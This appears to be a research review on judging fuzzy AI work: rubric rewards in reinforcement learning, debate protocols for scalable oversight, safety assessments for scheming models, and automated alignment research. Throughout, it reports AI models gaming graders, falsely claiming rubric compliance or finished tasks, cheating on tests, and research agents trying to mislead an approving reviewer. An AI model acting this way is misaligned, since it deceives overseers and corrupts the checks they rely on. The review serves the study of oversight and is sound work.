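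Models can also learn to get high scores by making false claims about their own answers. In *OPD Before RL* (2026), a model in training increasingly wrote that its answers satisfied the rubric when they lacked the required explanation. The researchers regraded such answers with a grader that had to quote supporting text for each criterion.

### Changing the rubric during training

Even without such tricks, a fixed rubric becomes less useful as the model improves. Late in the *OPD Before RL* experiment, all eight answers to a question received full marks 41 percent of the time. When that happens, no answer scores above average, so the model can't learn anything from the rubric score.

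*Rubric Curriculum RL* (Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) compares answers with one another instead of scoring each alone, using a frozen copy of the original model as the judge. For each criterion, an answer's reward is the share of the other answers it beats, so beating three out of four earns 0.75. Training starts with one criterion and adds another every 100 steps. The newest gets half the weight and the older ones split the rest equally, so with five criteria, each older one counts for 12.5 percent. The model therefore has less time to exploit any one criterion but is still rewarded for satisfying the older ones.

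The method improved on the original model by 14.6 percent on the full HealthBench set and by 25.4 percent on its consensus subset, and it beat training with a separate rubric for each question. In creative writing, the other area tested, it kept improving for more than 1,000 steps, while the older methods levelled off within a few hundred. However, the medical gains were measured by HealthBench scores, which often miss serious errors.

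*RARE* (Tian, Xu and colleagues, 2026) replaces a criterion only when every current answer gets full marks on it. If all the answers about the feverish child listed the warning signs, that criterion could be replaced by one on which the answers still differ. Models no longer get marks for meeting the old criterion, but in the paper's experiments they mostly continued to meet it.

In a test of the method on video scripts, new criteria aimed at flaws in the current scripts raised quality by 3.82 points out of 100 over fixed rubrics, while criteria that rewarded desirable qualities raised it by 1.98. GPT-5.4 wrote the new criteria and also scored the final scripts, which may have inflated the gains, although people who made blind comparisons also preferred the resulting scripts. Looking for flaws in actual answers seems the most promising way to catch problems like the aspirin, but the model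 writing the criteria would still have to identify aspirin as dangerous for the child.

Another approach leaves as few decisions as possible to the AI grader. In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a model extracts a specific value from the answer and an ordinary program compares it with the correct one. The model isn't given the correct value, so it can't copy it. A grader judges only the fuzzy criteria, and an answer that fails an essential criterion gets no reward, however well it does on the others. A medical version could check the paracetamol dose against the child's weight this way. Yu and colleagues tested the method on questions about images, where it beat training on exact checks alone by 0.8 to 1.7 points.

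Two proposals are simpler. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) leaves out some criteria at random at each step, and *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs the rubric's defects before training begins.

### Good answers that the rubric leaves out

Rubrics can also penalise good answers. A feverish child who is comfortable may not need any medicine, but an answer that says so instead of suggesting paracetamol would lose four points.

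*Judging Is Not Enumerating* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that language models are prone to this kind of omission. In one experiment, models saw a list of 15 words and a rule, such as "contains a double letter". They were better at judging whether a single word fit the rule than at listing all the words that did. As model size increased from 3 billion to 72 billion parameters, the score for judging rose from 0.60 to 0.77 and the score for listing from 0.26 to 0.48. In another experiment, models wrote tests for computer programs. These tests accepted only 19 to 42 percent of correct programs, because the models invented requirements.

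Such omissions are hard to notice. When Chen and colleagues planted mistakes in answer keys, models detected wrongly included items six to seven times as often as missing ones. Similarly, a reviewer of the fever rubric can question the line about antibiotics but has to think of aspirin unprompted.

The models in the main tests answered without reasoning first. Reasoning closed the gap in the word task, where a short rule determines the answer, but did not reliably close it in the program tests. Medical advice seems more like the program tests, though Chen and colleagues did not study medical rubrics.

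They also tried discarding any set of tests that rejected a program known to be correct. Wrongful rejections fell from a range of 58 to 92 percent to at most 5 percent, but only 5 to 39 percent of the sets survived. Someone writing a medical rubric could similarly test it on answers that physicians already consider excellent. That would expose criteria that are too narrow, but it would not reveal a missing warning about aspirin.

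### How accurate the grader has to be

Plesner and colleagues list four known biases in AI graders, which can be swayed by the order and length of the answers, the wording of the instructions and a preference for their own output. Scoring one answer at a time avoids the order bias that can arise when a grader compares answers in pairs. Length still matters under a rubric, because a longer answer has more chances to meet a criterion. Graders' preference for their own output is a concern when the grader is related to the model it grades, as in *Rubric Curriculum RL*.

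Graders also tend to be lenient. Mahmoud and colleagues compared five graders with their panel, and all five wrongly passed criteria more often than they wrongly failed them. On medical answers, the weakest grader wrongly passed 37 percent of criteria and wrongly failed 1 percent.

Whether such errors ruin training depends on whether a model can exploit them. Suppose a grader reverses 20 percent of its verdicts at random. An answer that meets a criterion gets credit 80 percent of the time, and one that misses it gets credit 20 percent of the time. The average benefit of meeting the criterion falls from 1 to 0.6, but training still favors meeting it. If the grader instead accepts any answer that claims to meet the criterion, the model can get full credit just by making the claim. Yu and colleagues argue that grading errors only add noise when the answers are fixed, but become incentives in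 training. This understates the problem for fixed answers, because a grader's bias towards longer answers can also distort a leaderboard.

Plesner and others had earlier tested the effect of random errors on a crisp task. Reversing up to 20 percent of coding test results lowered a model's performance by only about one point.

*A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* studies the harder case of fuzzy tasks, with real graders that make natural errors. Plesner and colleagues trained small models on medical, legal and financial questions with up to 12 graders, then had three leading models score the results. Training with Gemma 4 26B as the grader produced 95 percent of the improvement achieved with the best grader in each test. Gemma costs $0.45 per 1,000 HealthBench questions, while Claude Opus 4.6 would cost $133.20. The researchers picked Gemma after seeing the results, so another cheap grader might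 do worse. Some did much worse, and one left the smallest model scoring lower than before training.

Natural errors probably include systematic ones, but Plesner and colleagues did not measure how many or specifically test whether the models had learned to exploit them. Their training runs lasted about 100 steps. In Mahmoud and colleagues' study, the HealthBench score of the model with the weak grader peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. Steps in the two studies are not directly comparable, but a short run could end before such a decline begins.

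The leading models in Plesner and colleagues' study also scored the answers with the same kind of rubric that the training graders used. The finding is therefore good evidence that a cheap grader can teach a model to satisfy a rubric, but not that patients would get better advice. Developers could spend some of the savings on having physicians read the answers without a rubric and look for faults that nobody listed.

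## Debate between AI systems before a human judge

A second AI model can also look for faults that nobody listed. In a debate, one model answers a question, another attacks the answer, and a person who could not have judged the answer alone decides which model won. Developers would train both models to win. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed the method at OpenAI in *AI safety via debate* (2018). It is now the most developed attempt to preserve a complexity-theory guarantee when the basic checks are human judgements.

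### How taking turns helps a weak judge

In the original protocol, two models, Alice and Bob, see the same question and each state an answer. They then take turns making short statements in a zero-sum game, and the judge awards the win to the model that gave the most true and useful information.

Irving and colleagues give the example of choosing a holiday. Alice suggests Alaska and Bob suggests Bali. Alice objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge has to settle this last point without having to compare every destination. The method assumes that lying is harder than refuting a lie. Irving and colleagues say experiments must test this assumption in each setting.

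Their example of counting prime numbers shows how this could work. Suppose Alice says there are 26 primes below 100, when there are 25. She has to give separate counts for the numbers below 50 and the rest. If she says 15 and 11, Bob challenges the 11, because the true count is 10. She then has to split that range in the same way. After at most seven splits, they are arguing about a single number, such as 91. The judge works out that 91 is 7 × 13, so Alice loses. For primes below a million, 20 splits are enough, and the judge still tests only one number.

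Replies also help with claims that have no short certificate, such as the claim that no subset of a list adds up to a target. If the claim is false, Bob can refute it by producing a subset that does. A judge H who only checks certificates can settle questions of the form "there is an x for which H(q, x) is true". With one reply, the judge can settle questions of the form "there is an x such that, for every y, H(q, x, y) is true", and each further turn adds another "there is" or "for every".

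Irving and colleagues prove that a judge limited to polynomial time can settle any problem in PSPACE if both sides play perfectly and the number of turns can grow polynomially with the length of the question. PSPACE contains every problem a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. It includes all of NP, and most theorists believe it is much larger.

The proof assumes that the judge answers the final small question correctly. If the judge believes that 91 is prime, Alice can defend her count of 26. An honest debater who says 25 will lose, because the opponent can steer the debate to 91. Models trained with this judge would therefore learn to answer 26.

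### Human judgement as an oracle

The 2018 result also assumed that the debaters had unlimited computing power. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) removed that assumption for the honest debater and modelled human judgement as an oracle. In complexity theory, an oracle is a black box that answers a computation's yes-or-no question in one step, without revealing how the answer was reached. Software testers use the same word for a source of correct outputs.

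A task then consists of instructions, M, for which questions to ask people and how to combine the answers. Classical theory has powerful methods for checking the work of a single untrusted machine, but its main theorems fail when the computation queries a black box. Adding a second machine that competes with the first makes a guarantee possible again.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues measure the honest debater's running time, the judge's running time and the number of questions that real people must answer. During the debate, the models predict what people would say instead of asking them. Let T be the number of steps M takes and l the length of each question for people. O(T log T) means at most a constant multiple of T log T, and O(1) means a number that does not grow with the task.

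| | People's answers are fixed | People's answers vary at random |
|---|---|---|
| Honest debater's time | O(T log T) | O(K²T log T) |
| Judge's time | O(l log T) | O(K² + l log T) |
| Questions for people | O(1) | O(K²) |

When answers are fixed, Alice writes out every step, Bob names one he thinks is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. The honest side always wins, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. These bounds require cross-examination, in which the judge and debaters can question separate copies of a debater that can't coordinate their responses. Without cross-examination, the judge's time for fixed answers is O(S log T), where S is the memory the task needs.

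When answers vary, Alice wins with probability at least 3/5 if her claim is true and at most 2/5 if it is false. Repeating the debate and taking the majority result makes the verdict more reliable. This theorem assumes that M is K-Lipschitz, meaning that if the chance of a "yes" answer to each question changes by at most δ, the chance that M outputs "yes" changes by less than Kδ.

Suppose M outputs "yes" only if the answers to 100 independent questions are all "yes". If each answer has a 99 percent probability of being "yes", M outputs "yes" 37 percent of the time. If each probability falls to 98 percent, M outputs "yes" only 13 percent of the time. A change of one percentage point per question moves the result by more than 23 points, so K must be more than 23. The protocol saves human effort only when K is much smaller than the square root of T.

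The "constant number" of answers the protocol requires is large even when K is small. As published, the protocol has the judge collect 192d² log 100 answers to the disputed question, where d is 150K. For K = 1, this is about 20 million answers. Proofs like this rarely aim for small constants, so a practical version might need far fewer.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate the method with a review of whether caffeine helps college students learn. The instructions are to find the relevant studies, drop any with clear methodological flaws, keep only randomised trials that measured final exam results after at least six weeks, and combine those statistically. Suppose Alice examines 80 studies, leaves one out, and estimates that 75 percent of people would agree it has the flaw she describes. Bob disagrees and stops the debate there. The judge ignores the other 79 studies and sends this one question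 to human raters. Alice wins if very close to 75 percent of them see the flaw, and Bob wins if only 40 percent do.

Here the raters' answers decide whether Alice predicted their opinion correctly, not whether the study is actually flawed.

### Mistakes that neither debater can find

In the 2023 protocol, Alice has to write a complete argument in steps that people could check. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that this argument may be far too long to produce, even when the AI's own reasoning is short. The debaters could instead split the claim repeatedly, as with the primes, but this gives a dishonest debater a new way to deceive.

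In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano report that when they had people debate physics questions in 2020, a dishonest debater could often build an argument that both sides knew was wrong, even though neither could find the mistake. They call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

Barnes and Christiano's simplest example uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that mathematicians know is not prime, although nobody has published its factors. A liar says it has no prime factor below some number X and none above it. The honest debater can prove that one of these claims is false, but would have to find a factor to know which. The judge can't side with whoever says "there must be a mistake somewhere", because a liar can say the same about a long, correct proof. Barnes and Christiano admit that a judge could probably recognise this trick, but they believed they could build versions that were harder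 to recognise for every physics question they had studied.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changed the debaters' roles. Alice, the prover, still splits a claim into subclaims, but Bob, the estimator, only estimates how likely each one is to be true. Alice then chooses a subclaim and says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low. She earns points if she is right. The debate continues on that subclaim, and a person judges the last subclaim reached.

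Suppose Alice makes 100 subclaims, one of which is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob can give each subclaim a 99 percent chance of being true and still maintain that the main claim is false, because it fails if any subclaim is false. Alice can't tell where his probabilities are wrong, so she gains almost nothing by spreading her argument over so many subclaims.

However, a dishonest Bob could cast the same slight doubt on 100 true subclaims, so an honest Alice needs an argument that can withstand small doubts. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call a decomposition ρ-stable if the conclusion changes with probability at most ρε whenever each sub-answer is wrong with probability at most ε. An argument that needs all 100 subclaims has a ρ of 100, because one randomly placed mistake gives each subclaim a 1 percent chance of being wrong but always breaks the argument.

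Majorities can be much more stable. Suppose 60 of 90 trials find that a drug works. At least 15 of those 60 would have to be wrong before the drug lost its majority. If the 15 wrong trials are chosen at random, each of the 60 has a 1 in 4 chance of being wrong and the conclusion always fails, so ρ is 4. If only 46 of the 90 trials support the drug, one wrong trial is enough, so ρ is 46.

If Alice is honest, has a stable argument and can answer its subclaims, the theorem guarantees her an average score of at least 1/ρ^(d+1), where d is the depth of the debate. If she lies, Bob can push her average score close to zero. If no stable argument exists, the protocol rejects the claim even when it is true, which is safer than accepting a false claim but doesn't help someone who needs the answer. An early version of the paper defined stability incorrectly, which invalidated its main theorem. A later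 version corrected the error.

The bound on Bob's effort grows with 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims at each step. This factor is 512 for three subclaims and about 10⁸¹ for 90. The guarantee is therefore useful only when Alice splits each claim into a few parts, so she would need to arrange the 90 drug trials into intermediate groups.

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) replaces this with a simpler protocol for the same class of problems. Bob either shows that Alice's argument is too sensitive to small errors, in which case she loses, or picks a subclaim to debate further. If Alice falsely claims that 60 of 90 trials support the drug, at least 15 of those 60 claims must be false, so Bob has at least a 1 in 4 chance of picking a false one at random. If settling each claim takes three such layers, Bob reaches a false final claim at least once in 64 debates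 on average. About 190 debates would give him a 95 percent chance of catching the lie, whereas checking everything would take 729,000 human judgements.

In this protocol, honesty is each side's best strategy whatever the other does, and this holds for every question, not just on average. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol that treats human judgement as a black box can do substantially better, so further progress must use knowledge of how people judge.

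In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) use one model instead of two debaters. They doubt that two models would have equal abilities and that one of them would be truthful. They show that a judge can verify a single model's work by spot-checking it, provided the result would still hold if a small fraction of the human answers were wrong.

### When people share a mistake

All of these theorems count an answer as correct if M would produce it from people's answers. If nearly everyone thinks 91 is prime, the "correct" number of primes below 100 is 26, and a successful debate will reliably produce that answer. The theorems still hold, but the actual number is 25. Similarly, if raters wrongly consider every small trial flawed, the caffeine review will leave out good evidence even if Alice and Bob follow the rules.

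Disagreement among raters is less of a problem for the theory, because the oracle can return "yes" 60 percent of the time if 60 percent of people would say yes. That may be enough when people's opinions set the standard, as with a client's logo. But debate also needs the instructions M, and there are no agreed instructions for combining small judgements into a verdict on an essay or a housing policy. Bowkis and colleagues also doubt that debate can properly combine correlated evidence.

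Wrong verdicts can do further harm during training. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) studies debaters that must learn what the judge will accept. It constructs problems that a learner can master after d mistakes if every verdict is right, but on which k wrong verdicts cause a number of mistakes proportional to d × k. In standard online learning, k wrong labels eventually add little more than k mistakes.

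Geoffrey Irving, one of debate's inventors, accepts much of this criticism. He writes that systematic human bias can make the result unsafe before the debate protocol comes into play, and calls this "a big issue". In *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, he proposes assuming that people are wrong on at most a small fraction of questions and letting Bob overrule their answers on that fraction. Alice then wins only if her argument still holds after any changes Bob makes.

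The main weakness, as Irving himself points out, is that the fraction depends on which questions one counts. If people are wrong about 1 percent of a million ordinary questions, trained debaters might steer every debate towards one of those 10,000 questions. A reader asked how anyone could measure the fraction without knowing the right answers. One suggestion in reply was to compare ordinary judgements with those of larger, more expert teams, but this would miss any mistakes the experts share.

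Other replies concern the choice of judges and arguments. Irving and colleagues suggested in 2018 that developers could select or train better judges, take majority votes, and use debate only for questions that people judge well. Brown-Cohen and colleagues argue that anyone relying on fuzzy judgements should distrust a conclusion that requires many of them to be exactly right. It is therefore reasonable to require stability, which protects against scattered mistakes but not against a misreading that affects all 60 favourable drug trials.

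### Experiments on questions with answer keys

Most debate experiments use questions with known answers so that researchers can tell whether the judge chose correctly. They therefore test how well arguments persuade human or model judges of the truth on crisp tasks. In the 2018 experiment, a program had to identify a handwritten digit from six pixels of its image. It was right 59.4 percent of the time when the pixels were random, and 88.9 percent when an honest and a dishonest debater took turns choosing them.

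Later studies used reading-comprehension questions. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), debate helped human judges when skilled people argued, but not when GPT-4 did. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) found that debate between AI models helped judges who could not see the text the debaters had read.

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) tested AI judges on a wider range of tasks. Judges did better with debate than with "consultancy", in which a single model argues for one answer. The paper calls consultancy a weak baseline because that answer is wrong half the time. On reading tasks where only the debaters had the text, judges did better with debate than when they answered alone, but worse than when they could read the text. Results were mixed on tasks where judges had the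 same information as the debaters.

Some recent experiments focus on judges who start out wrong. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports that people's accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 percent after a debate. It also reports that the benefit carried over to related subtopics, but the p-value of 1.0 provides no evidence for that. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people with strong prior beliefs judged factual claims about COVID-19. They were right 70.1 percent of the time with debate, while AI judges imitating such people were right 78.5 percent of the time.

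Unlike those studies, *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) trained models to win debates, using competition-style mathematics and a weaker AI model as the judge instead of a person. When a model trained alone, its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell, as it learned to exploit the judge's mistakes. Adding a critic that was rewarded for convincing the judge that a solution was wrong kept the judge reliable for much longer. Peak accuracy was 74.7 percent with the critic, 72.6 percent without it and 77.3 percent when the researchers trained the model on the answer key.

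This worked only after Kenton and colleagues limited the length of the critic's arguments. In early runs, the critic wrote longer and longer criticisms and won almost every debate, so it must have defeated many correct solutions. Debate relies on the truth being easier to defend than to refute, but in these runs it was harder. A limit of up to 150 words fixed this, but it also left the critic less room to explain real mistakes.

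Kenton and colleagues say developers most need debate for open-ended research, summaries of long documents and value judgements, but they did not test it on any of these tasks. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) used subjective questions and found that models argued more persuasively for positions they already favoured. The questions had no answer key, so the study couldn't show whether those positions were better. Researchers could come closer to testing debate on fuzzy work by planting a serious flaw in a policy report and checking whether a debate makes judges more likely to notice it.

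## Safety assessments of advanced AI

Before a company releases a new AI model, it has to decide whether the model is safe. The evidence may include tests of the model's honesty, attempts to provoke it into misbehaving and studies of its internal workings, and somebody has to combine all this into one judgement. Bowkis and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute call this judgement an overall safety assessment and define it as an estimate of the probability that the model is not scheming, meaning that it is not pursuing a hidden objective. The estimate should be calibrated, so that among models given a 1 percent chance of scheming, about one in a hundred is scheming.

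One popular plan is to have AI agents do more and more of this research. Each generation of agents would help assess the next, so a single bad assessment could undermine all the later ones. If each assessment had a 5 percent chance of wrongly clearing a dangerous model, the chance of at least one such mistake in ten generations would be about 40 percent.

Bowkis and colleagues are concerned with research that convinces everyone the next model is safe when it isn't. They assume that the agents are not sabotaging the work. They also set aside the possibility that the research yields no way to make the model safe, because the developers would at least know they had failed.

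### How a careful assessment could go wrong

Researchers can't directly measure whether a powerful model is safe, because they would have to put it in situations where it could cause serious harm and see what it did. They measure proxies instead, such as its answers in honesty tests or the behaviour of smaller models deliberately made to misbehave.

Someone then has to interpret the proxies. Suppose a model behaves honestly in all of 1,000 tests. By a standard statistical rule, we can be 95 percent confident that it would misbehave in less than about 0.3 percent of similar situations. But a scheming model that recognised the tests would also pass all 1,000. The result is less reassuring the more likely the model was to recognise the tests, and no standard rule gives that probability.

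The next step is to combine many such results, which is difficult when they depend on the same assumptions.

In most sciences, later experiments eventually expose errors of judgement, as they did with the belief in a luminiferous aether. With advanced AI, releasing the model is the experiment that would expose an overly optimistic safety assessment, and the release could be catastrophic.

*Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* (Griffin, 2026) describes a trade-off between direct and safe feedback. Giving a new drug to patients shows directly whether it works, but may kill them. Testing it in a petri dish is safe, but the result may not carry over to patients. Developers who want more capable AI can often get feedback that is both fairly direct and fairly safe. For example, it is hard to tell whether a research idea is good, but benchmark scores eventually show whether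 it helped. Griffin claims that the danger of building more capable AI does not come from measuring progress.

Alignment research may have no middle ground between learning from real-world outcomes and asking people whether the research looks good. The first is not an option, because nobody can deploy a misaligned superintelligence, observe the catastrophe and then correct the model. The second is safe, but it rewards research for looking good. Griffin thinks the ability of automated alignment research to keep up with capabilities depends heavily on finding tasks with better feedback.

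A task can be unsafe to verify without being fuzzy. For example, "Would this model seize control of the company's servers if it could?" is a fairly precise question that an experiment could answer, but the experiment would be too dangerous to run.

### Ten papers that share an assumption

To show how combining evidence can fail, Bowkis and colleagues imagine that agents have written ten papers, each with evidence that the next model is not scheming. Suppose the odds that the model is dangerous start out even, and each paper on its own would halve them. If the papers are independent, the ten together reduce the odds to 1 to 1,024, a probability of about 0.1 percent.

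Suppose instead that all ten papers assume the same theory of why AI models behave as they do, and their uncertainty comes entirely from that theory. The other nine papers then add nothing to the first, so we should halve the odds only once, which gives a 33 percent probability of danger. Between these extremes, the probability depends on how many independent pieces of evidence the papers provide.

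| Independent pieces of evidence | Odds of danger | Probability of danger |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 to 1,024 | 0.1% |
| 5 | 1 to 32 | 3% |
| 2 | 1 to 4 | 20% |
| 1 | 1 to 2 | 33% |

Every paper in this example could be sound and honest about its uncertainty. The mistake is treating the papers as independent, so a reviewer who checked them one at a time would miss it.

A shared assumption also limits the value of further research that relies on it. Suppose the ten papers are independent evidence if the theory is right and worthless if it is wrong. Suppose also that we are 90 percent sure of the theory after reading them. The probability of danger is then 0.9 × 0.1 percent plus 0.1 × 50 percent, or about 5 percent. A thousand more papers that took the theory for granted would leave it at about 5 percent. An experiment that made us 99 percent sure of the theory would reduce the probability of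 danger to about 0.6 percent.

Some connections between papers are obvious, such as a shared technique, but others are hard to find. Bowkis and colleagues point out that a group of papers can depend on one another even when no two of them do. Suppose either exactly one of three papers is wrong or all three are, and the four possibilities are equally likely. Each paper is wrong half the time, and any two are both wrong a quarter of the time, as they would be if they were independent. But all three are wrong a quarter of the time, twice as often as they would be if all three were independent.

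Assessors could rely on a few key papers, whose connections would be easier to trace, but they would have to trust whoever chose the papers. They could also map the connections in a diagram called a Bayesian network, which some methods for writing safety cases already use. This would help with connections that somebody has noticed.

### Why mistakes by AI may be harder to find

Human researchers also misread proxies and overlook shared assumptions. Bowkis and colleagues expect the problem to be worse with AI agents, partly because training on human approval does not remove the errors that reviewers tend to miss.

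Agents may also make mistakes that no person would. For instance, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal to the model that it is being tested. A reviewer might not think to look for this. Models can sometimes recognise an author from subtle clues, so the wording of a test could also reveal that it is a test, which would be even harder to notice.

Agents that share weights and training data will tend to make the same mistakes, as AI peer reviewers do. They can also produce far more work than people can check carefully. Suppose a human team writes 20 papers, a tenth of them have a serious error, and reviewers catch 80 percent of those errors. On average, 0.4 flawed papers get through. If agents write 500 papers at half the human team's error rate, and hurried reviewers catch half of the errors, about 12 flawed papers get through.

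Eventually, agents may use arguments or concepts that people can't follow at all. They may also design the safety metrics that other agents optimize, so a flaw in one metric could affect everything built on it.

These are reasons to expect more undetected errors, but they don't measure how many there are. Bowkis and colleagues claim only that reviewed AI research could contain more errors than equivalent human research. They do cite company tests of models from spring 2026. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45 percent of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29 percent of samples. They acknowledge that many such errors are still fairly easy to catch, but say this may change as the tasks become harder to check.

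### What breaking the problem into parts leaves unsolved

Debate and similar methods break a hard question into smaller ones that people can judge. Bowkis and colleagues have two objections to relying on these methods for safety assessments.

The first objection to breaking a safety assessment into smaller questions is that some of them will still be fuzzy. For example, experts could disagree about how much an experiment on a small, deliberately misaligned model reveals about a much larger one, and a wrong answer could invalidate any assessment that relies on the experiment. Breaking up a question still helps if the parts are easier to judge than the whole, but nobody knows how often that is true in alignment research.

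Their second objection is that existing methods have no good way to combine correlated answers. A debate usually concerns a chain of reasoning in which the conclusion follows if every step is true. In a safety assessment, the answers are probabilities that depend on one another. Two debaters could agree that each of the ten papers halves the odds of danger and still put the probability of danger at 0.1 percent when it should be 33 percent. One debater could object that the papers are not independent, but the judge would then have to decide how dependent they are, which may be as hard as the original question.

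Developers could instead train agents on related tasks that are easier to grade and hope that the skill carries over. For example, an agent could learn to predict the results of existing honesty tests, which might help it design better ones. But if the existing tests don't measure honesty well, the agent may only learn to predict the results of bad tests. To find out whether the skill had carried over, developers would need to judge the new tests, which was the problem they started with.

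### Why Leike and Carlsmith are more hopeful

Leike (2023), in *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, argued that judging work is generally easier than doing it. Spectators can tell who is winning a match they could not play in, and shoppers can choose a smartphone they could not build. He claimed that the same is true of academic research, including alignment research, and that AI assistants would make judging easier still by pointing out flaws, such as software bugs, that people could then confirm.

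Leike's examples are easier to judge than a safety assessment because the rules of the game determine who won, and the shopper's preference determines which phone is best for her. A safety assessment has no score, and its judge has no right to decide the answer by preference. When asked about harder cases, Leike doubted that we have a good system for telling which economic policies are good.

Leike's *Alignment is not solved* (January 2026) reports that Anthropic's models became much better behaved during 2025, as measured by AI agents that try to provoke misbehaviour, and that simple changes to training worked well. He argues that researchers need to build a model that is as good as they are at alignment research and that they trust to do it, rather than align a superintelligence themselves. He says they will be able to understand the model's work because alignment research is their own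 field. He expects such a model to emerge through small improvements, so that safeguards can improve alongside it.

Leike acknowledges that hard fuzzy tasks are the main gap. His team spent much of 2025 on them and made little progress, and he thinks tasks requiring research taste could become a bottleneck. He suggests several ways around it, such as letting models try many ideas, filtering the results and having models replicate the most interesting ones repeatedly. He also notes that decisions based on taste take up only a small fraction of researchers' time.

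Replication would catch lucky results but not an assumption that every replication shares. A quick decision can also determine whether months of work are useful. A reply to *Alignment is not solved* adds that fuzzy judgements are hard to isolate, because an agent writing ordinary code constantly decides what to plot and which patterns to mention. It also argues that science corrects itself because different groups make different mistakes, and that this would stop working if one model, or several similar ones, did most of the research.

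The philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025), in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, separates alignment work by how people can evaluate it.

| Kind of work | How people evaluate it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| "Number go up" | Check whether a measure improved | Making a model less sycophantic |
| Normal science | Experiments, predictions and mathematics | Testing whether training a model to write insecure code makes it misbehave in other ways |
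| Conceptual research | Thinking and arguing | Working out a strategy for threats that nobody can test yet |

Carlsmith is optimistic about normal science because people have a good record of judging it, even without a single metric to optimize. He also thinks experiments on AI are unusually convenient, since researchers can inspect a model's internals and run tests at computer speed. He is more worried about conceptual research, on which people disagree persistently. He proposes automating the experimental work first, then using it to improve the methods for judging conceptual research. For example, researchers who can grade problems at difficulty levels 1 and 2 could train a model on level 1 and test it on level 2. This would give some evidence about level 3, which they can't grade, as long as the step from 2 to 3 resembles the step from 1 to 2.

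He also distinguishes judging a piece of work from judging the process that produced it. We trust a colleague's research partly because we have reason to believe she is trying to get it right. That kind of evidence is harder to get for an AI model, though tools for reading its internals might eventually provide it.

Carlsmith accepts that a safety case is partly conceptual, because someone has to combine different kinds of evidence into one estimate of risk. He is cautiously optimistic that the first trustworthy AI researchers won't require major conceptual advances.

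His standard for automating research is also lower than the one for a safety assessment. He argues that getting research as good as that of top human experts requires evaluators to recognise high-quality work, but not to determine whether its conclusions are true. Philosophers, for example, can often recognise a good paper even when they disagree with it. A safety assessment also has to be accurate, because even an excellent one would mislead a company deciding whether to release a model if it put the risk at 0.1 percent when it was really 33 percent.

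### What agents have done when success was measurable

Agents have already done well at alignment research that comes with a score. Wen, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, studied how to train a strong model using only a weaker model's judgements, a stand-in for people supervising AI that is smarter than they are. Their measure was the share of the performance gap recovered:

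gap recovered = (student's score − weak teacher's score) / (best possible score − weak teacher's score)

The best possible score here is what the student achieves when it trains on correct answers. If the teacher is right 60 percent of the time and the best possible score is 80 percent, a student that scores 70 percent has recovered half the gap.

Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) summarizes a study in which two researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and recovered 0.23 of the gap. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for five days, 800 hours in total, at a cost of about $18,000, and recovered 0.97. Their best method also recovered 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding. The second-best recovered 0.75 on mathematics but made coding worse. When the researchers tried one of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's own training system, it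 made no significant difference.

The agents also cheated in ways that none of the researchers had predicted. In one case, they worked out the correct answer to a test question by changing only that answer and checking whether the overall score rose. On a coding task, agents ran the programs they were supposed to judge. The researchers disqualified the cheating they detected, but they let agents submit answers for scoring unlimited times, so the 0.97 may partly reflect a good fit to that test.

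In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 a wider set of problems, asking them to reduce ten failures in small models, including deception, sycophancy and invented claims. For each failure, the agents tried to improve three to five benchmarks at once. The overall score was a geometric mean, so a method that made no progress on one benchmark would score zero, even if it closed half of the gap to a perfect score on two others.

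The top methods reduced all ten failures on benchmarks the agents had never seen, and the gains held on models up to 4.7 times larger. These methods also beat the best ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers on all seven failures for which the researchers had proposed something. The comparison favored the agents, because each researcher had up to eight hours to write an idea and could not revise it after seeing results, while the agents' method was the best of about 150 attempts. More surprisingly, agents that started from a human idea did no better than agents that chose their own direction.

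Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4 percent). In most of these, the agent resubmitted the same method in the hope of getting a better score by chance, but in eight it tried to mislead the reviewer that approved its plans. The agents, the reviewer and the final check on suspected cheating all used Claude Opus 4.8, so the true rate could be higher if the model tends to overlook its own cheating.

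In a further experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After about 60 hours, that version scored 65 percent on a behavioural audit, compared with 72 percent for the released model. This is impressive for about 2,400 training examples. However, Sonnet 5 had been optimising for the audit, so the score is weaker evidence about behaviour the audit doesn't cover.

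These experiments support Leike's view that research agents are close, at least where someone can supply a good measure. Wen and colleagues spent far less time understanding and checking the agents' ideas than they would have spent inventing them. This is direct evidence of a judging advantage. They expect this advantage to shrink if developers reward agents only for results, because the agents' ideas may become hard to verify.

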